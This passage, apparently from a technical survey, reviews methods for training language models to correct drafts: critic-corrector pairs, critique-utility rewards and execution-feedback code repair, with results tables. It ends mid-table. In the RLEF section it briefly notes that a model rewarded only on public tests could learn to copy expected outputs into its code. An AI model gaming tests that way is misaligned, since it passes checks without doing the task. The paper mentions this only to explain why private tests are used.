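Adding training examples in which the correction equals the draft can help a good deal. In *Generate Then Correct*, He, Wang and Luo (2026) trained a small corrector to extract opinions from restaurant reviews. For each opinion, the output has four parts, all of which must be right: the thing reviewed, its category, the words expressing the opinion, and whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. To make drafts, they had a language model insert a single error into correct outputs, and they added one unchanged pair for each sentence. On one of two test sets, the corrector raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 49.75 to 52.40. Without the unchanged pairs it reached only 50.15, so most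 of the gain depended on teaching the corrector when to leave a draft unchanged.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from diffusion language models, which can revise any position in a text instead of writing from left to right. The models had to repair programs containing corrupted tokens. Over four steps of refinement, the score of a version trained only on masked and corrupted tokens rose slightly, from 0.197 to 0.205. When the researchers added a small loss on tokens that were already correct, the score fell from 0.204 to 0.182. The added loss made the model confident about more positions, including wrong ones. With one token replaced, the model flagged no tokens as errors in 53% of programs, compared with 44% without the added loss. The researchers trained each version only once and call the difference modest.

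These results are compatible. Training on examples of unchanged drafts tends to lower both the damage rate and the repair rate, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Yang and colleagues on Llama2-7B. Whether that raises accuracy depends on how many drafts are right to begin with. About half of the restaurant drafts were right, so the corrector had many correct drafts to preserve. In the program repair test, the drafts were corrupted, and a more cautious corrector mainly missed errors. A developer who doesn't know how good the drafts will be in use can't choose the right proportion of unchanged examples in advance.

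### Errors in training and errors in use

Planting errors is easy, but the corrector then learns to fix the kinds of errors that people chose to plant. He et al. spread their planted errors about evenly over the four parts of the output, but their generator's real errors were distributed quite differently. Of the 260 real errors that involved only one part, 58% concerned the opinion words and only 8% the sentiment. The corrector reduced sentiment errors by 19% and opinion errors by 8%. Another 170 errors were not confined to one part, and the planted errors were not designed to cover that type.

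The model in *Reviser* (2026) writes by moving a cursor and inserting or deleting tokens, and some versions were trained on text with planted mistakes. The researchers inserted one wrong token as though the model had just written it, then measured the probability that the model would delete it next. This probability was a little over 0.5 for a token taken from the nearby text, as in training, and 0.14 to 0.19 for a random token. For a plausible but wrong token suggested by GPT-2, it was 0.05, about the same as for a correct token. This last case matters most because language models' errors are usually plausible rather than random.

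The failures described in *Beyond Replacement* (2026) follow the same pattern. Its editor accepted "Let break" where the original sentence had "Let's break". Given a stray "Ric" before "fiber", it completed the fragment to "Richet" and overwrote "fiber". The researchers attribute such failures to training labels defined position by position, which lead the model to make whatever edit looks reasonable locally, even if it moves the text away from the original sentence.

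One improvement is to train on errors that a model actually makes. *BackPlay* (2026) contrasts two earlier correctors for diffusion language models on this point. One learned to spot tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and the other learned from the model's own predictions. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) also trains its corrector on a model's predictions. Self-corrective learning used real model errors from the start, because both the generator and the corrector add drafts to the pool.

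The drafts don't have to come from the same model, however. Welleck and colleagues' corrector scored less than a point lower on GSM8k when trained on GPT-Neo's drafts than when trained on drafts from the GPT-3 version it later revised. Aligner improved answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2, although neither had written any of the drafts in its training data. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found transfer across subjects as well. Models often correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own. Fine-tuning on examples of errors followed by corrections reduced this gap by 76%, including on mathematics, although over 98% of the sampled examples came from other subjects. Whether the training errors are realistic seems to matter more than whether they come from the same model or subject. When one model both drafts and revises, training also changes its drafts, so the errors in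 its training data become outdated. SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method, covers this problem in its analysis of supervised baselines.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

Researchers usually evaluate a corrector trained on pairs by comparing accuracy before and after revision. A rise in accuracy shows that the revised outputs are better, but not that the corrector has learned to revise, because a model that has only become better at the task will also produce better second answers.

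*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) tests a method that includes self-corrective learning as a special case. A model answers factual questions, revises its answers, and trains on the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The loss covers only the revised answers. When the original version of Phi3-mini, a small open model, wrote all the first answers, 29.4% of them were right, compared with at most 37.4% of the revised answers. By the usual comparison of revised answers with first answers, the corrector improves accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

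Moskvoretskii and colleagues then let the updated model write the drafts as well. The best accuracy was 39.4% for revised answers and 39.2% for first answers, though the two figures may come from different rounds of training. Training only on revisions had taught the model to answer better the first time, and revising added almost nothing. The 8-point gain in the first arrangement may therefore also have come mostly from the corrector being better at answering, which the frozen generator would have hidden by holding first answers at 29.4%. The smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B showed even less sign of learning to revise, as its best revised accuracy did not exceed its best first-answer accuracy in any setting.

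One way to test for this is to train a model to answer directly, using the same corrected outputs but not the drafts. Ji and colleagues made this comparison with Alpaca-7B. Answers that the original model wrote and Aligner revised had a net win rate of 23.1% for helpfulness and 0.4% for harmlessness over answers from a directly fine-tuned Alpaca-7B. Training on the corrected answers alone was apparently enough for the safety gains. The advantage in helpfulness is better evidence that revision contributes something, although the revised answers also benefited from a second model.

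Most of these correctors receive no feedback. For those that do, comparing outputs before and after correction can't isolate the feedback's effect. Welleck and colleagues compared correction with and without feedback, but they trained a separate corrector for each condition. In arithmetic, the corrector with feedback also learned to predict that feedback, so it may have become better at finding errors unaided. Separating these effects would require running that same corrector without feedback, which they did not do.

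## Training a critic and a corrector as a pair

A corrector needs critiques to learn from, and people can't write one for every draft, so researchers train a second model as the critic. Some also train the corrector to respond to critiques. Others keep the corrector fixed and reward the critic when its critiques lead to good revisions. With a fixed corrector, any gain comes from better feedback rather than from the corrector learning to use feedback.

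### One problem through the loop

Xi and colleagues illustrate the loop with a problem: for how many positive integers x is x² + 4x + 4 less than 20? The draft sets up the inequality correctly, rewrites it as (x + 2)² < 16, and ends with the answer 5. The critique marks the first step as correct and the second as wrong, because the right-hand side should still be 20. It also gives the correct count, 2. The revision starts from (x + 2)² < 20, shows that only x = 1 and x = 2 satisfy it, and answers 2.

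The corrector seems to have done what the critique asked, but it could have copied the 2, because the critique includes the final answer as well as the error's location and correction. The draft also contains a second error that the critique doesn't mention. The inequality (x + 2)² < 16 leaves only x = 1, so even with the wrong second step the count should have been 1, not 5. The corrector either redid the later steps properly or worked towards the answer it was given. A critique that stopped at "the right-hand side should be 20" would have been a better test.

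### Training both models

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained the critic on automatically corrupted versions of correct reasoning steps. In their school mathematics task, a step is an equation in which placeholders such as number0 stand for the numbers in the problem. A program swaps a number, or changes or drops an operator, then fills in a template that describes the change, such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect", where #0 labels the equation. The critic, a 220-million-parameter model, learns to produce this description from the problem and the corrupted equation. It also trains on correct equations, for which it should report no error.

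The other two tasks use different templates. One is a logic task, in which the model derives a conclusion from a fact and five artificial rules, and the feedback may be that a link between the fact and the rules is missing. In the other, the model reads about someone behaving badly, states the moral norm involved, and writes what the person should have done. The program might change "It's hurtful to make fun of your classmates" to "You should make fun of your classmates", with the feedback that this is a contradiction.

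A second model both drafts and revises. It first trains on a tenth of the training data to solve the task directly. It then samples several attempts at each problem, and an oracle critic compares one of them with the correct steps and gives feedback. Given the problem, its own attempt and the feedback, the model trains to write the correct steps. The trained critic replaces the oracle only at test time. The target is always the full correct solution, even when the feedback covers just one of several errors, so the loss rewards correct steps whether or not the feedback covers them.

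On SVAMP, a set of school word problems, the smaller of two reasoning models wrote 47.2% of equations correctly with this training and a critic, compared with 34.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model improved from 46.7% to 53.8%. In the logic task, correct conclusions rose from 94.1% to 97.3%. Human judges found 73 of 100 moral actions relevant to the accompanying stories, up from 58, though they agreed with one another only moderately. Paul and colleagues also tested their method with GPT-Neo on GSM8K, where it reached 23.4%, compared with the 21.2% that self-corrective learning had reached without feedback.

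They then ran the smaller model without its critic, a test that Welleck and colleagues had not run on their own corrector. It wrote 39.8% of equations correctly. Of the 13.1-point gain, 5.7 points came from better unaided answers and 7.4 depended on having the critic at test time. Part of the 7.4 may come from the second attempt itself, since the model gets no chance to revise without the critic.

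A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the model used the feedback. Paul and colleagues replaced a share of the oracle's feedback with random feedback at test time. The model did worse than with the trained critic when a quarter of the feedback was random, and the feedback did significant harm when more than half was random. A model that ignored feedback would have been unaffected. Random feedback can be wrong about whether there is an error as well as about what the error is, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of information the model relied on.

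Repeating the experiment with random feedback during training shows when a corrector learns to ignore its critic. When less than half of the training feedback was random, the model did about as well as with perfect feedback. When more than three quarters was random, the model later did no better with the oracle than with the much weaker trained critic, so it had stopped using either. Supervised training can therefore teach a model to use feedback if the feedback usually points to the right revision.

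Paul and colleagues reviewed 100 cases by hand. In some, the critic's feedback was correct but the revised equation was still wrong. In others, the draft had several mistakes and the critic identified only some of them.

They also claim that people can replace the critic at test time, but the experiment behind this used the oracle instead of people. With the oracle, the smaller model wrote 66.0% of equations correctly, up from 47.2%, but it also had three rounds of feedback instead of one. The oracle's feedback used the same templates that the model had trained on, whereas a person might write "you've taken the apples away from the wrong pile", which requires a different kind of understanding.

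Xi and colleagues trained both models on critiques in ordinary prose. They produced flawed solutions in three ways: sampling from Llama3-8B until it made a mistake, raising the randomness of its output from a chosen step onwards, and having it insert a mistake of a specified type. GPT-4o then wrote the critiques, given a correct solution and, for the last two kinds, information about where the error was. After filtering, 76,321 critiques remained for fine-tuning the critic. They trained the corrector, also Llama3-8B, on ordinary solutions and on 8,000 revisions that GPT-4 had written in response to critiques.

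### Why imitating good critiques is not enough

Training a critic by imitation can make it good at judging drafts but not much help in revising them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of solutions it correctly judged as right or wrong rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original Qwen2.5-14B revised its solutions using the fine-tuned model's critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques usually indicated where the error was, then gave vague advice or restated the problem.

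Training a critic by imitation can also make the corrector's answers worse. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic for GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger than the critic. In one task, GPT-3 sorts words alphabetically, and 63.7% of its drafts were correct. After GPT-3 revised them using feedback from a critic trained on lists with planted errors, only 38.9% were correct. In one example, the list was already in order, but the critic's feedback was that "melted" was in the wrong place, so GPT-3 moved it.

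### Rewarding the critic for the revision

Akyürek and colleagues then trained this critic further with reinforcement learning. The critic writes a critique, GPT-3 revises its draft, and the critic's reward is the similarity between the revision and a reference answer. For sorted lists, similarity is 1 minus the share of words that would have to change. For summaries and plans for everyday tasks, it is the overlap in wording. Accuracy on the lists rose to 66.1%. For the list with "melted", the critic now wrote that the order was correct, and GPT-3 left the list unchanged. Most of the 27-point recovery probably came from GPT-3 spoiling fewer correct lists, because the final accuracy was only 2.4 points above the drafts' accuracy.

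A reference answer isn't always available, and many tasks have more than one good answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead reward a critique f by its critique utility, the probability that a revision based on it is better than the draft:

CU(f | x, y₀) = P(y₁ is preferred to y₀), where y₁ is drawn from p(y₁ | x, y₀, f).

For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the corrector writes five revisions from each. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the draft in both orders and scores it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A critique's utility is the average score of its five revisions. If three revisions win both comparisons, one ties and one loses, the utility is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

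Training then moves the critic towards the distribution

p*(f | x, y₀) ∝ p(f | x, y₀) exp(CU(f | x, y₀)/β),

where p is the critic before training and β limits how far it can move. If β is 0.2, for example, a critique with utility 0.7 gains a factor of exp(0.4/0.2), about 7.4, over one with utility 0.3. Suppose that simply trying again would have raised the utility of all four critiques by 0.2. Each of them gains the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. The training signal therefore depends only on how critiques of the same draft compare with one another. Average utility on a test set still needs a retry control.

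To check that the revisions mattered, Yu and colleagues trained other critics on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. Across dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code, an untrained LLaMA-3-8B critic had an average utility of 75.8%, as judged by GPT-4. Training on preferred critiques lowered it to 72.9%, while training on critique utility raised it to 84.3%. How good a critique looks to a reader is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps the revision. Human evaluators only slightly preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques to those of the critic trained on preferences, by 38.0% to 29.5% with the rest ties, but preferred the revisions made from them by 47.5% to 27.0%.

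Tang and colleagues combined a reward for judging the draft with one for improving it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if it correctly judges whether the draft is right. If it correctly flags a wrong draft, it also receives λ times the share of revisions that reach the right answer. For example, with λ = 1, if the critic flags a wrong draft and three of eight revisions are correct, its reward is 1.375. They first trained with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, then continued with λ = 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. R1-Qwen-14B is a model of the same size trained for long reasoning. In each case, the critic started from the same model as the corrector.

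| Corrector and test | Draft | Supervised critic | Verdict reward | Revision reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench | 45.8 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench | 77.7 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.3 |

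Qwen2.5-14B gained another 2.7 to 4.3 points when the revision reward was added, but R1-Qwen-14B changed little. The revision reward may not explain the gain, because the critics in the last column had also trained for longer than those in the column before. Continuing training for the same time with λ = 0 would separate the two effects.

The verdict reward alone improved revisions in every row, although it does not depend on the revisions. One reason may be that when the critic's verdicts are more accurate, fewer correct drafts are changed. Another may be that checking a hard solution often requires solving the problem, and a critic that has solved it can give the corrector more information.

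The revision reward also changes when flagging a draft earns the critic a higher reward than approving it. Suppose a draft is wrong with probability q, and a share s of revisions to wrong drafts fix them. Flagging the draft earns q(1 + λs) on average and approving it earns 1 − q, so flagging earns more when q is above 1/(2 + λs). With the verdict reward alone, this threshold is 0.5. With λ = 1 and s = 0.5, it drops to 0.4. The reward then favors flagging some drafts that are probably right, which gives the corrector more chances to introduce errors.

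### How much the critique adds to another attempt

Three of these studies include some form of retry control. Akyürek and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same instruction for every draft, "Improve the answer", because Saunders and colleagues had found revision without a critique hard to beat. Yu and colleagues had the correctors revise without a critique. Xi and colleagues deleted the critiques from their revision data and trained another copy of Llama3-8B on the rest, so they compare two correctors. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and those for Yu and colleagues use the LLaMA-3-8B critic trained on critique utility.

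| Study and test | Draft | Revision without critique | Revision with trained critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, sorted lists | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 0.2 |
| Xi and colleagues, GSM8K | 54.8 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 3.2 |
| Xi and colleagues, MATH | 17.2 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 0.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K | 42.1 | 54.4 | 71.0 | 16.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, MATH | 17.1 | 22.9 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
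| Yu and colleagues, MBPP (code) | 35.8 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 3.9 |

On the sorted lists, a trained critic led to only 2 more correct lists per 1,000 than a fixed three-word instruction. The critic did have an advantage over several rounds, in which the fixed instruction sometimes made GPT-3 scramble correct lists. It also did better on plans for everyday tasks, where one measure of overlap with the reference was 21.3 out of 100 with the trained critic and 15.5 with the fixed instruction. Human critiques raised that score to 39.1, so GPT-3 could use much better feedback than the critic supplied.

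The MATH result from Xi and colleagues is more surprising, because their corrector was trained on thousands of critiques and revisions. A copy that was never given a critique did just as well with one attempt per problem. The critic helped more clearly when the researchers sampled five revised answers and took the most common one. Accuracy was then 30.7% with the critic and 26.1% without it.

Yu and colleagues found by far the largest differences. Most of these come from training the critic, since the same LLaMA-3-8B critic led to scores of 58.1% on GSM8K and 25.4% on MATH before training. Three of their five untrained critics had a lower average utility than revision without a critique.

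Training with a critic can also improve the corrector's first answers. In another experiment, Xi and colleagues used the critic while the corrector was generating its own training data. Whenever the corrector answered a training problem incorrectly, the critic commented on the answer and the corrector tried again. Correct revisions became new examples of solving the problem directly. After three rounds, the model answered 75.5% of GSM8K problems correctly by itself, compared with 64.6% when it had collected its examples without a critic. Adding the critic at test time then raised accuracy only to 75.8%. The researchers conclude that the model had already learned most of what the critic could teach it. It had become better at the task, as in the experiments of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, and gained less from critiques.

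### When the critic supplies the answer

A large difference between revision with and without a critique doesn't show how the critique helped. The critic may have pointed out a mistake that the corrector then fixed, or it may have solved the problem itself and given the corrector the solution. The distinction hardly matters if the only goal is better answers, but a corrector needs little skill to copy an answer, and a critic that can solve the problem could have replaced the corrector.

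The results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with some of this. Their best critic on GSM8K and MATH was LLaMA-3-70B, a much larger model that they used without further training. Its critiques led to accuracies of 76.1% and 36.9%, compared with 71.0% and 32.3% for the best of the trained LLaMA-3-8B results above. Four of the five correctors were smaller or older models, which a stronger model could easily help by telling them the answer. But larger models are also better at finding mistakes, so accuracy alone can't show whether the critiques helped by giving away answers. One could test this by putting a wrong final answer into an otherwise correct critique and seeing whether the corrector copies it.

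Tang and colleagues tried to limit the problem by removing from the supervised data any critiques that might reveal the solution. The revision reward used afterward has no such restriction, so a critique that contains the answer gets the same reward as a hint that leads the corrector to it.

The templates *REFINER* uses for equations make it harder for feedback to reveal the answer, because "the operator in #0 is incorrect" doesn't name the right one. But if there are only four operators to choose from, the feedback still narrows the choice to three. The feedback for moral stories comes closer to revealing the answer, since it includes a phrase from the correct norm as a hint. At test time, the trained critic has to predict that phrase.

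In open-ended writing, a model can add what a critique requests without correcting the error. One GPT-3 summary wrongly describes a girl named Summer as too shy to ask Jeffery out, when he is the shy one. Given a critique that the summary should mention he isn't sure how to ask her, GPT-3 adds a sentence saying so but leaves the false one in place. Akyürek and colleagues count this as a partial success, and a reward based on overlap with a reference summary might well give it partial credit too.

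### Working with a new partner

A critic whose reward depends on one corrector may also learn phrases that work only on that model. Akyürek and colleagues checked whether their critic's language had drifted. Nearly all its critiques of lists and plans were grammatical, but its critiques of summaries were often repetitive or generic, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." Since they used only GPT-3 as the corrector, they couldn't tell whether such critiques would help another model. The most informative test pairs several critics with several correctors, as later experiments with teacher and student models do.

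The other studies include only partial tests. Paul and colleagues gave their small critic's feedback to GPT-3.5, along with a few examples of how to use it. On SVAMP, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.6%. In the logic task, another version of GPT-3.5 improved from 17.4% to 26.8% on intermediate steps, but by only 1.6 points on conclusions. A model that had not trained with the critic could therefore use its feedback, though the test had no control in which the model retried without feedback.

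Yu and colleagues used LLaMA-3-70B as a corrector only at test time. Critics trained on critique utility helped it more than revising without a critique did, while critics trained on preferred critiques helped it less. This is good evidence that critics trained on utility had not adapted narrowly to the correctors used in training, although the new corrector came from the same model family. Xi and colleagues found that a critic with 3 billion parameters could help correctors with up to 14 billion on MATH. On the easier GSM8K, the larger correctors had little left to gain. RefCritic also improved results for larger reasoning models, but by filtering out solutions before a majority vote. This shows that its verdicts are useful on other models' work, but not whether its advice would help those models revise.

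A corrector can also work with a critic it wasn't trained with. When Xi and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter critic with GPT-4o, the corrector's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 63.3% to 79.5%, so it clearly had not become dependent on the original critic. But GPT-4o had written the critiques used to train that critic, so its style was familiar. GPT-3.5 is a better test of an unfamiliar critic. On MATH, it judged only 51.3% of solutions correctly, compared with 75.7% for the trained critic, yet its critiques led to slightly higher final accuracy, 25.6% against 24.3%.

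The corrector repaired 16.2% of wrong answers with the trained critic and 14.3% with GPT-3.5. Given the final accuracies, it must also have made about 37% of correct answers wrong with the trained critic, compared with about 20% with GPT-3.5. This extra damage probably offset the small gain in repairs, so pairing the corrector with its intended critic brought no advantage on this test.

Training only the critic also leaves any weakness in the corrector untouched. Yu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and want to train correctors to make better use of critiques. In one list, GPT-3 had written "injustice" where the original word was "unjust". The trained critic described the substitution correctly, but GPT-3, acting as the corrector, returned the list unchanged. Even when every critique was correct, GPT-3 sorted only 75.9% of lists properly after one revision. Some of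 the remaining lists had several errors and may have needed another round, but in the others GPT-3 failed to apply a correct critique.

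## Code repair trained on compiler errors, tests and execution traces

Trained critics are often wrong, so when a revision based on their feedback fails, either the critic or the corrector may be at fault. Code removes much of this doubt because a computer can run the draft and record what happened. This feedback comes from outside the model, takes little effort to collect, and is accurate about how the program behaved. Running the revision then shows whether the repair worked.

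Take an invented function that should return the second largest number in a list of different numbers:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    top = second = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > top:
            second = top
            top = n
    return second
```

A test calls the function with [5, 3, 4] and expects 4, but the function returns 0. A bare "fail" reveals only that the draft is wrong. The test itself adds an input and the right answer for it, and the error message, "expected 4 but got 0", adds the wrong answer. An execution trace lists the variables as the program runs:

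| Number just read | top | second |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

The trace shows that reading 4 changed nothing, because the function updates `second` only when it finds a new maximum. The repair is to store n in `second` when n lies between `second` and the current maximum. A written critique could include that instruction, but this feedback does not.

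The repaired function passes the test but is still wrong. For [-5, -3, -4], it returns 0 instead of -4 because both variables start at 0. A corrector that sees only the failed test gets no information about this other bug.

### Making broken programs to learn from

Yasunaga and Liang (2020), in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, trained a corrector called DrRepair on compiler errors. It takes a broken C or C++ program with the compiler's error message and reported line number, then chooses a line and rewrites it. In their example, the compiler reports an error on line 9, where the program gets the size of a variable `a`, but the mistake is on line 5, which declares `a` as a single character instead of a string. To help the model trace an error to its source, they connected each symbol in the message to every place it occurs in the program.

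DrRepair's training data came from 310,000 working programs on a programming contest site, which were damaged by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing punctuation, types, names and keywords. The versions that no longer compiled were kept with the compiler's messages, giving about 1.5 million examples. The feedback matches the revision in each example because the planted error causes the compiler's message and the target undoes that error. DrRepair fully repaired 68.2% of the programs in DeepFix, a set of C programs by students on an introductory course, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier system.

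Planted errors differ from real ones here too. Python programmers on GitHub leave out parentheses about ten times as often in nested expressions as elsewhere, and random deletion doesn't reproduce this. *Break-It-Fix-It* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2021) therefore ran the corrector on real broken programs and kept every fix that a parser or compiler accepted. It trained a second model, the breaker, on these pairs of broken and fixed code in reverse, to teach it to damage good code in realistic ways. It then trained the corrector on the pairs from both models and repeated the cycle.

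On short Python programs, a corrector trained on random damage repaired 62.0% of real errors. Two rounds of the cycle raised this to 90.5%, or to 88.6% without the breaker. Most of the gain thus came from the corrector's own verified repairs of real errors. On DeepFix, where they started from DrRepair, the cycle raised the repair rate from 66.1% to 71.7%. (This later paper gives DrRepair the lower figure.)

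In the paper's formal description, the corrector receives only the broken code, and the parser or compiler serves as a verifier that filters the training data. The experiment therefore shows the value of true pass or fail labels, but it does not test whether a corrector can use an error message. The standard for success is also low. A Python repair counts if the parser accepts it and the edit is small, even if the program no longer does what its author intended. Yasunaga and Liang acknowledge that they could not automatically check whether repairs preserved the intended behavior.

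*Self-Edit*, by Kechi Zhang and colleagues (2023), applies a similar idea to programs written by language models. It runs each draft program on the example test in the problem statement and passes the result to a fine-tuned editor as a comment.

### Repair against fresh samples

Each repair uses a model call that could have generated a new program instead. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, point out that the Self-Edit study does not account for this. They compared repair with fresh sampling, allowing each method the same number of programs, and used Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any training for repair. For each program that failed a test, the model explained the failure and wrote a repaired version. Ten drafts with one repair each make up to 20 programs, so they were compared with 20 independent programs.

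In that arrangement, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS, a set of programming problems, was 1.05 times the rate for fresh samples. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that rate. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on the same problems, and only with many drafts. Using the budget for more drafts helped more than using it for more repairs, probably because it raised the chance that one draft was close to a working program.

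Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations of the failures were limiting repair. They showed 40 failing GPT-4 programs to 16 human programmers and collected two explanations of each failure. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the pass rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%.

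The drafts and the corrector were the same in both conditions, so the explanations caused the difference. Copying code from the explanations can't account for much of it, since only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained pseudocode or explicit Python beyond single expressions. A manual check found obvious inaccuracies in 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations and in 7 of the human ones, although the test results they explained were correct.

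Two projects from 2024 trained models to write better explanations. *NExT* gives the model a trace of variable values and has it reason about the bug and propose a repair. It then trains the model on the reasoning that led to working programs. *LeDex* collects explanations of wrong programs together with repairs, filters them by running the repairs, and uses them for supervised training and then reinforcement learning. This filtering can let through mistaken explanations, as with the critiques that Xi and colleagues selected.

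### RLEF: rewarding the final program

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Its method, reinforcement learning with execution feedback, rewards the model based on the final program it submits. It used no written explanations or example repairs.

An episode begins with the problem statement, and the model writes a program. A computer runs it on the public tests, the examples that contestants can see. If any test fails, the model receives the input with the expected and actual outputs, or else a record of the crash, timeout or memory failure. It then writes another program. The episode ends when a program passes the public tests or after three attempts. Private tests, which the model never sees, help decide the reward:

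- The final program earns 1 if it passes all public and private tests, and −1 if it fails any.
- A response without valid code costs 0.2.

An episode earns 0.8 if the draft contains no valid code, the second program fails and the third is correct. The reward also includes a penalty of β log(π/ρ), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to its response and ρ is the probability under the original model. With β set to 0.05, this discourages the model from drifting too far from the original. Because the messages reveal expected outputs, a model rewarded on public tests alone could learn to copy them into its code, and the private tests prevent this.

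In one published episode, the task is to find the largest remainder when a is divided by b, where both numbers lie between l and r and a is at least b. The first program printed half of r, which gave 13 instead of 12 for l = 8 and r = 26. The second tried every divisor, which would have given the right answer but taken about two minutes for one line of the test. The feedback was that execution took too long. The third program passed every test using a short formula, which neither feedback message contained.

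Gehring and colleagues compared revision with independent attempts, allowing three programs for each method. The figures are percentages of CodeContests test problems solved by one submitted program.

| Model | Independent attempts | Revision with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 1.2 |
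| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 | −1.0 |

Before training, revision worked about as well as starting over, which agrees with the earlier budget study. The paper's text sometimes gives 38.0% instead of 40.1% for the trained 70B model. The comparison favors revision somewhat, because the low sampling temperature made independent attempts similar. But the trained models still did better with revision when the researchers raised the temperature and allowed larger budgets.

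The evidence for the 8B model is less consistent than it appears in the table. On the validation problems, which the researchers used to select their models, the trained 8B model solved 16.2% with independent attempts and 17.2% with revision, a difference of 1 point. The 70B model's difference on the same problems was 11.7 points.

Training the models to imitate successful episodes did not produce the same ability. The researchers collected 313,639 of these episodes from the original 70B model and fine-tuned both models on the final programs. The 8B model then solved 10.0% of the test problems and the 70B model 27.2%, slightly less than before fine-tuning. One reason may be that the original models often returned the same program after an error, whereas the models trained with RLEF made larger changes.

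The trained models also improved on two easier problem sets that used differently worded feedback. With revision, the 70B model's score rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+.

### Replacing the feedback

Larger changes alone could explain some of these gains, since a model that tries three different programs has more chances to succeed than one that repeats itself. To check whether the trained models used the messages, Gehring and colleagues replaced the messages at test time with errors from running a wrong solution to an unrelated problem on that problem's tests. Each episode still ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests.

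With unrelated feedback, the trained models repaired far fewer errors. The chance that a single episode produced a correct program fell, and the drop grew as the model was allowed more attempts, but the chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeded fell only slightly. The researchers conclude that without useful feedback the models resort to trying a variety of plausible programs. They report these results in plots, without exact figures.

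This comparison is the best evidence among the code studies that training taught a model to use the content of feedback. It uses the same model and stopping rule throughout, so neither better first drafts nor extra attempts can explain the difference. But unrelated errors may mislead the model as well as deprive it of information, so the drop could be larger than the gain specific to feedback. Measuring that gain would require a retry control.

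The closest thing to such a control is another 8B model, which the researchers trained without execution feedback and simply asked to try again. It solved 10.9% of test problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with feedback and 10.5% for the original. The 5.1-point difference could come from the feedback itself or from the rule for when to stop. The model without feedback always had to write three programs, even if its first passed the public tests, so it could replace a correct program with a wrong one. In the main experiment, the model stopped once a program passed, so it could not make this mistake.

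Gehring and colleagues also trained a separate corrector, using supervised training to turn each of 1.48 million failed programs into a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem. A single-attempt model followed by this corrector solved 12.6% of test problems, compared with 10.9% for the single-attempt model alone and 16.0% for the single model that both drafted and revised. The corrector's training examples contained no test results, and a random correct solution often has little in common with the failed program, so this comparison is weak evidence that separate correctors are worse in general.

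### Revising without seeing the test results

CoCoS, the method introduced in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trains a model to revise its own code and uses tests only to compute the reward. The model writes a program, receives a fixed instruction to correct it, and writes another without the information RLEF provides about whether any test failed.

If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests passed by the draft and the revision, the reward is

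R = (r₂ − r₁) + γr₁, with γ = 0.5.

The reward is 1 when a completely wrong draft becomes right and 0.5 when a right draft stays right, with a penalty of 0.5 when a right draft becomes wrong. Giving partial credit for each test, instead of an all-or-nothing reward, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy after revision from 51.2% to 54.2% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

The researchers compared CoCoS with a separate corrector built by the method of Welleck and colleagues. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP, with repair and damage rates calculated from the published changes:

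| Method | Draft accuracy | Revised accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate corrector | 43.8% | 48.8% | 20% | 14% |
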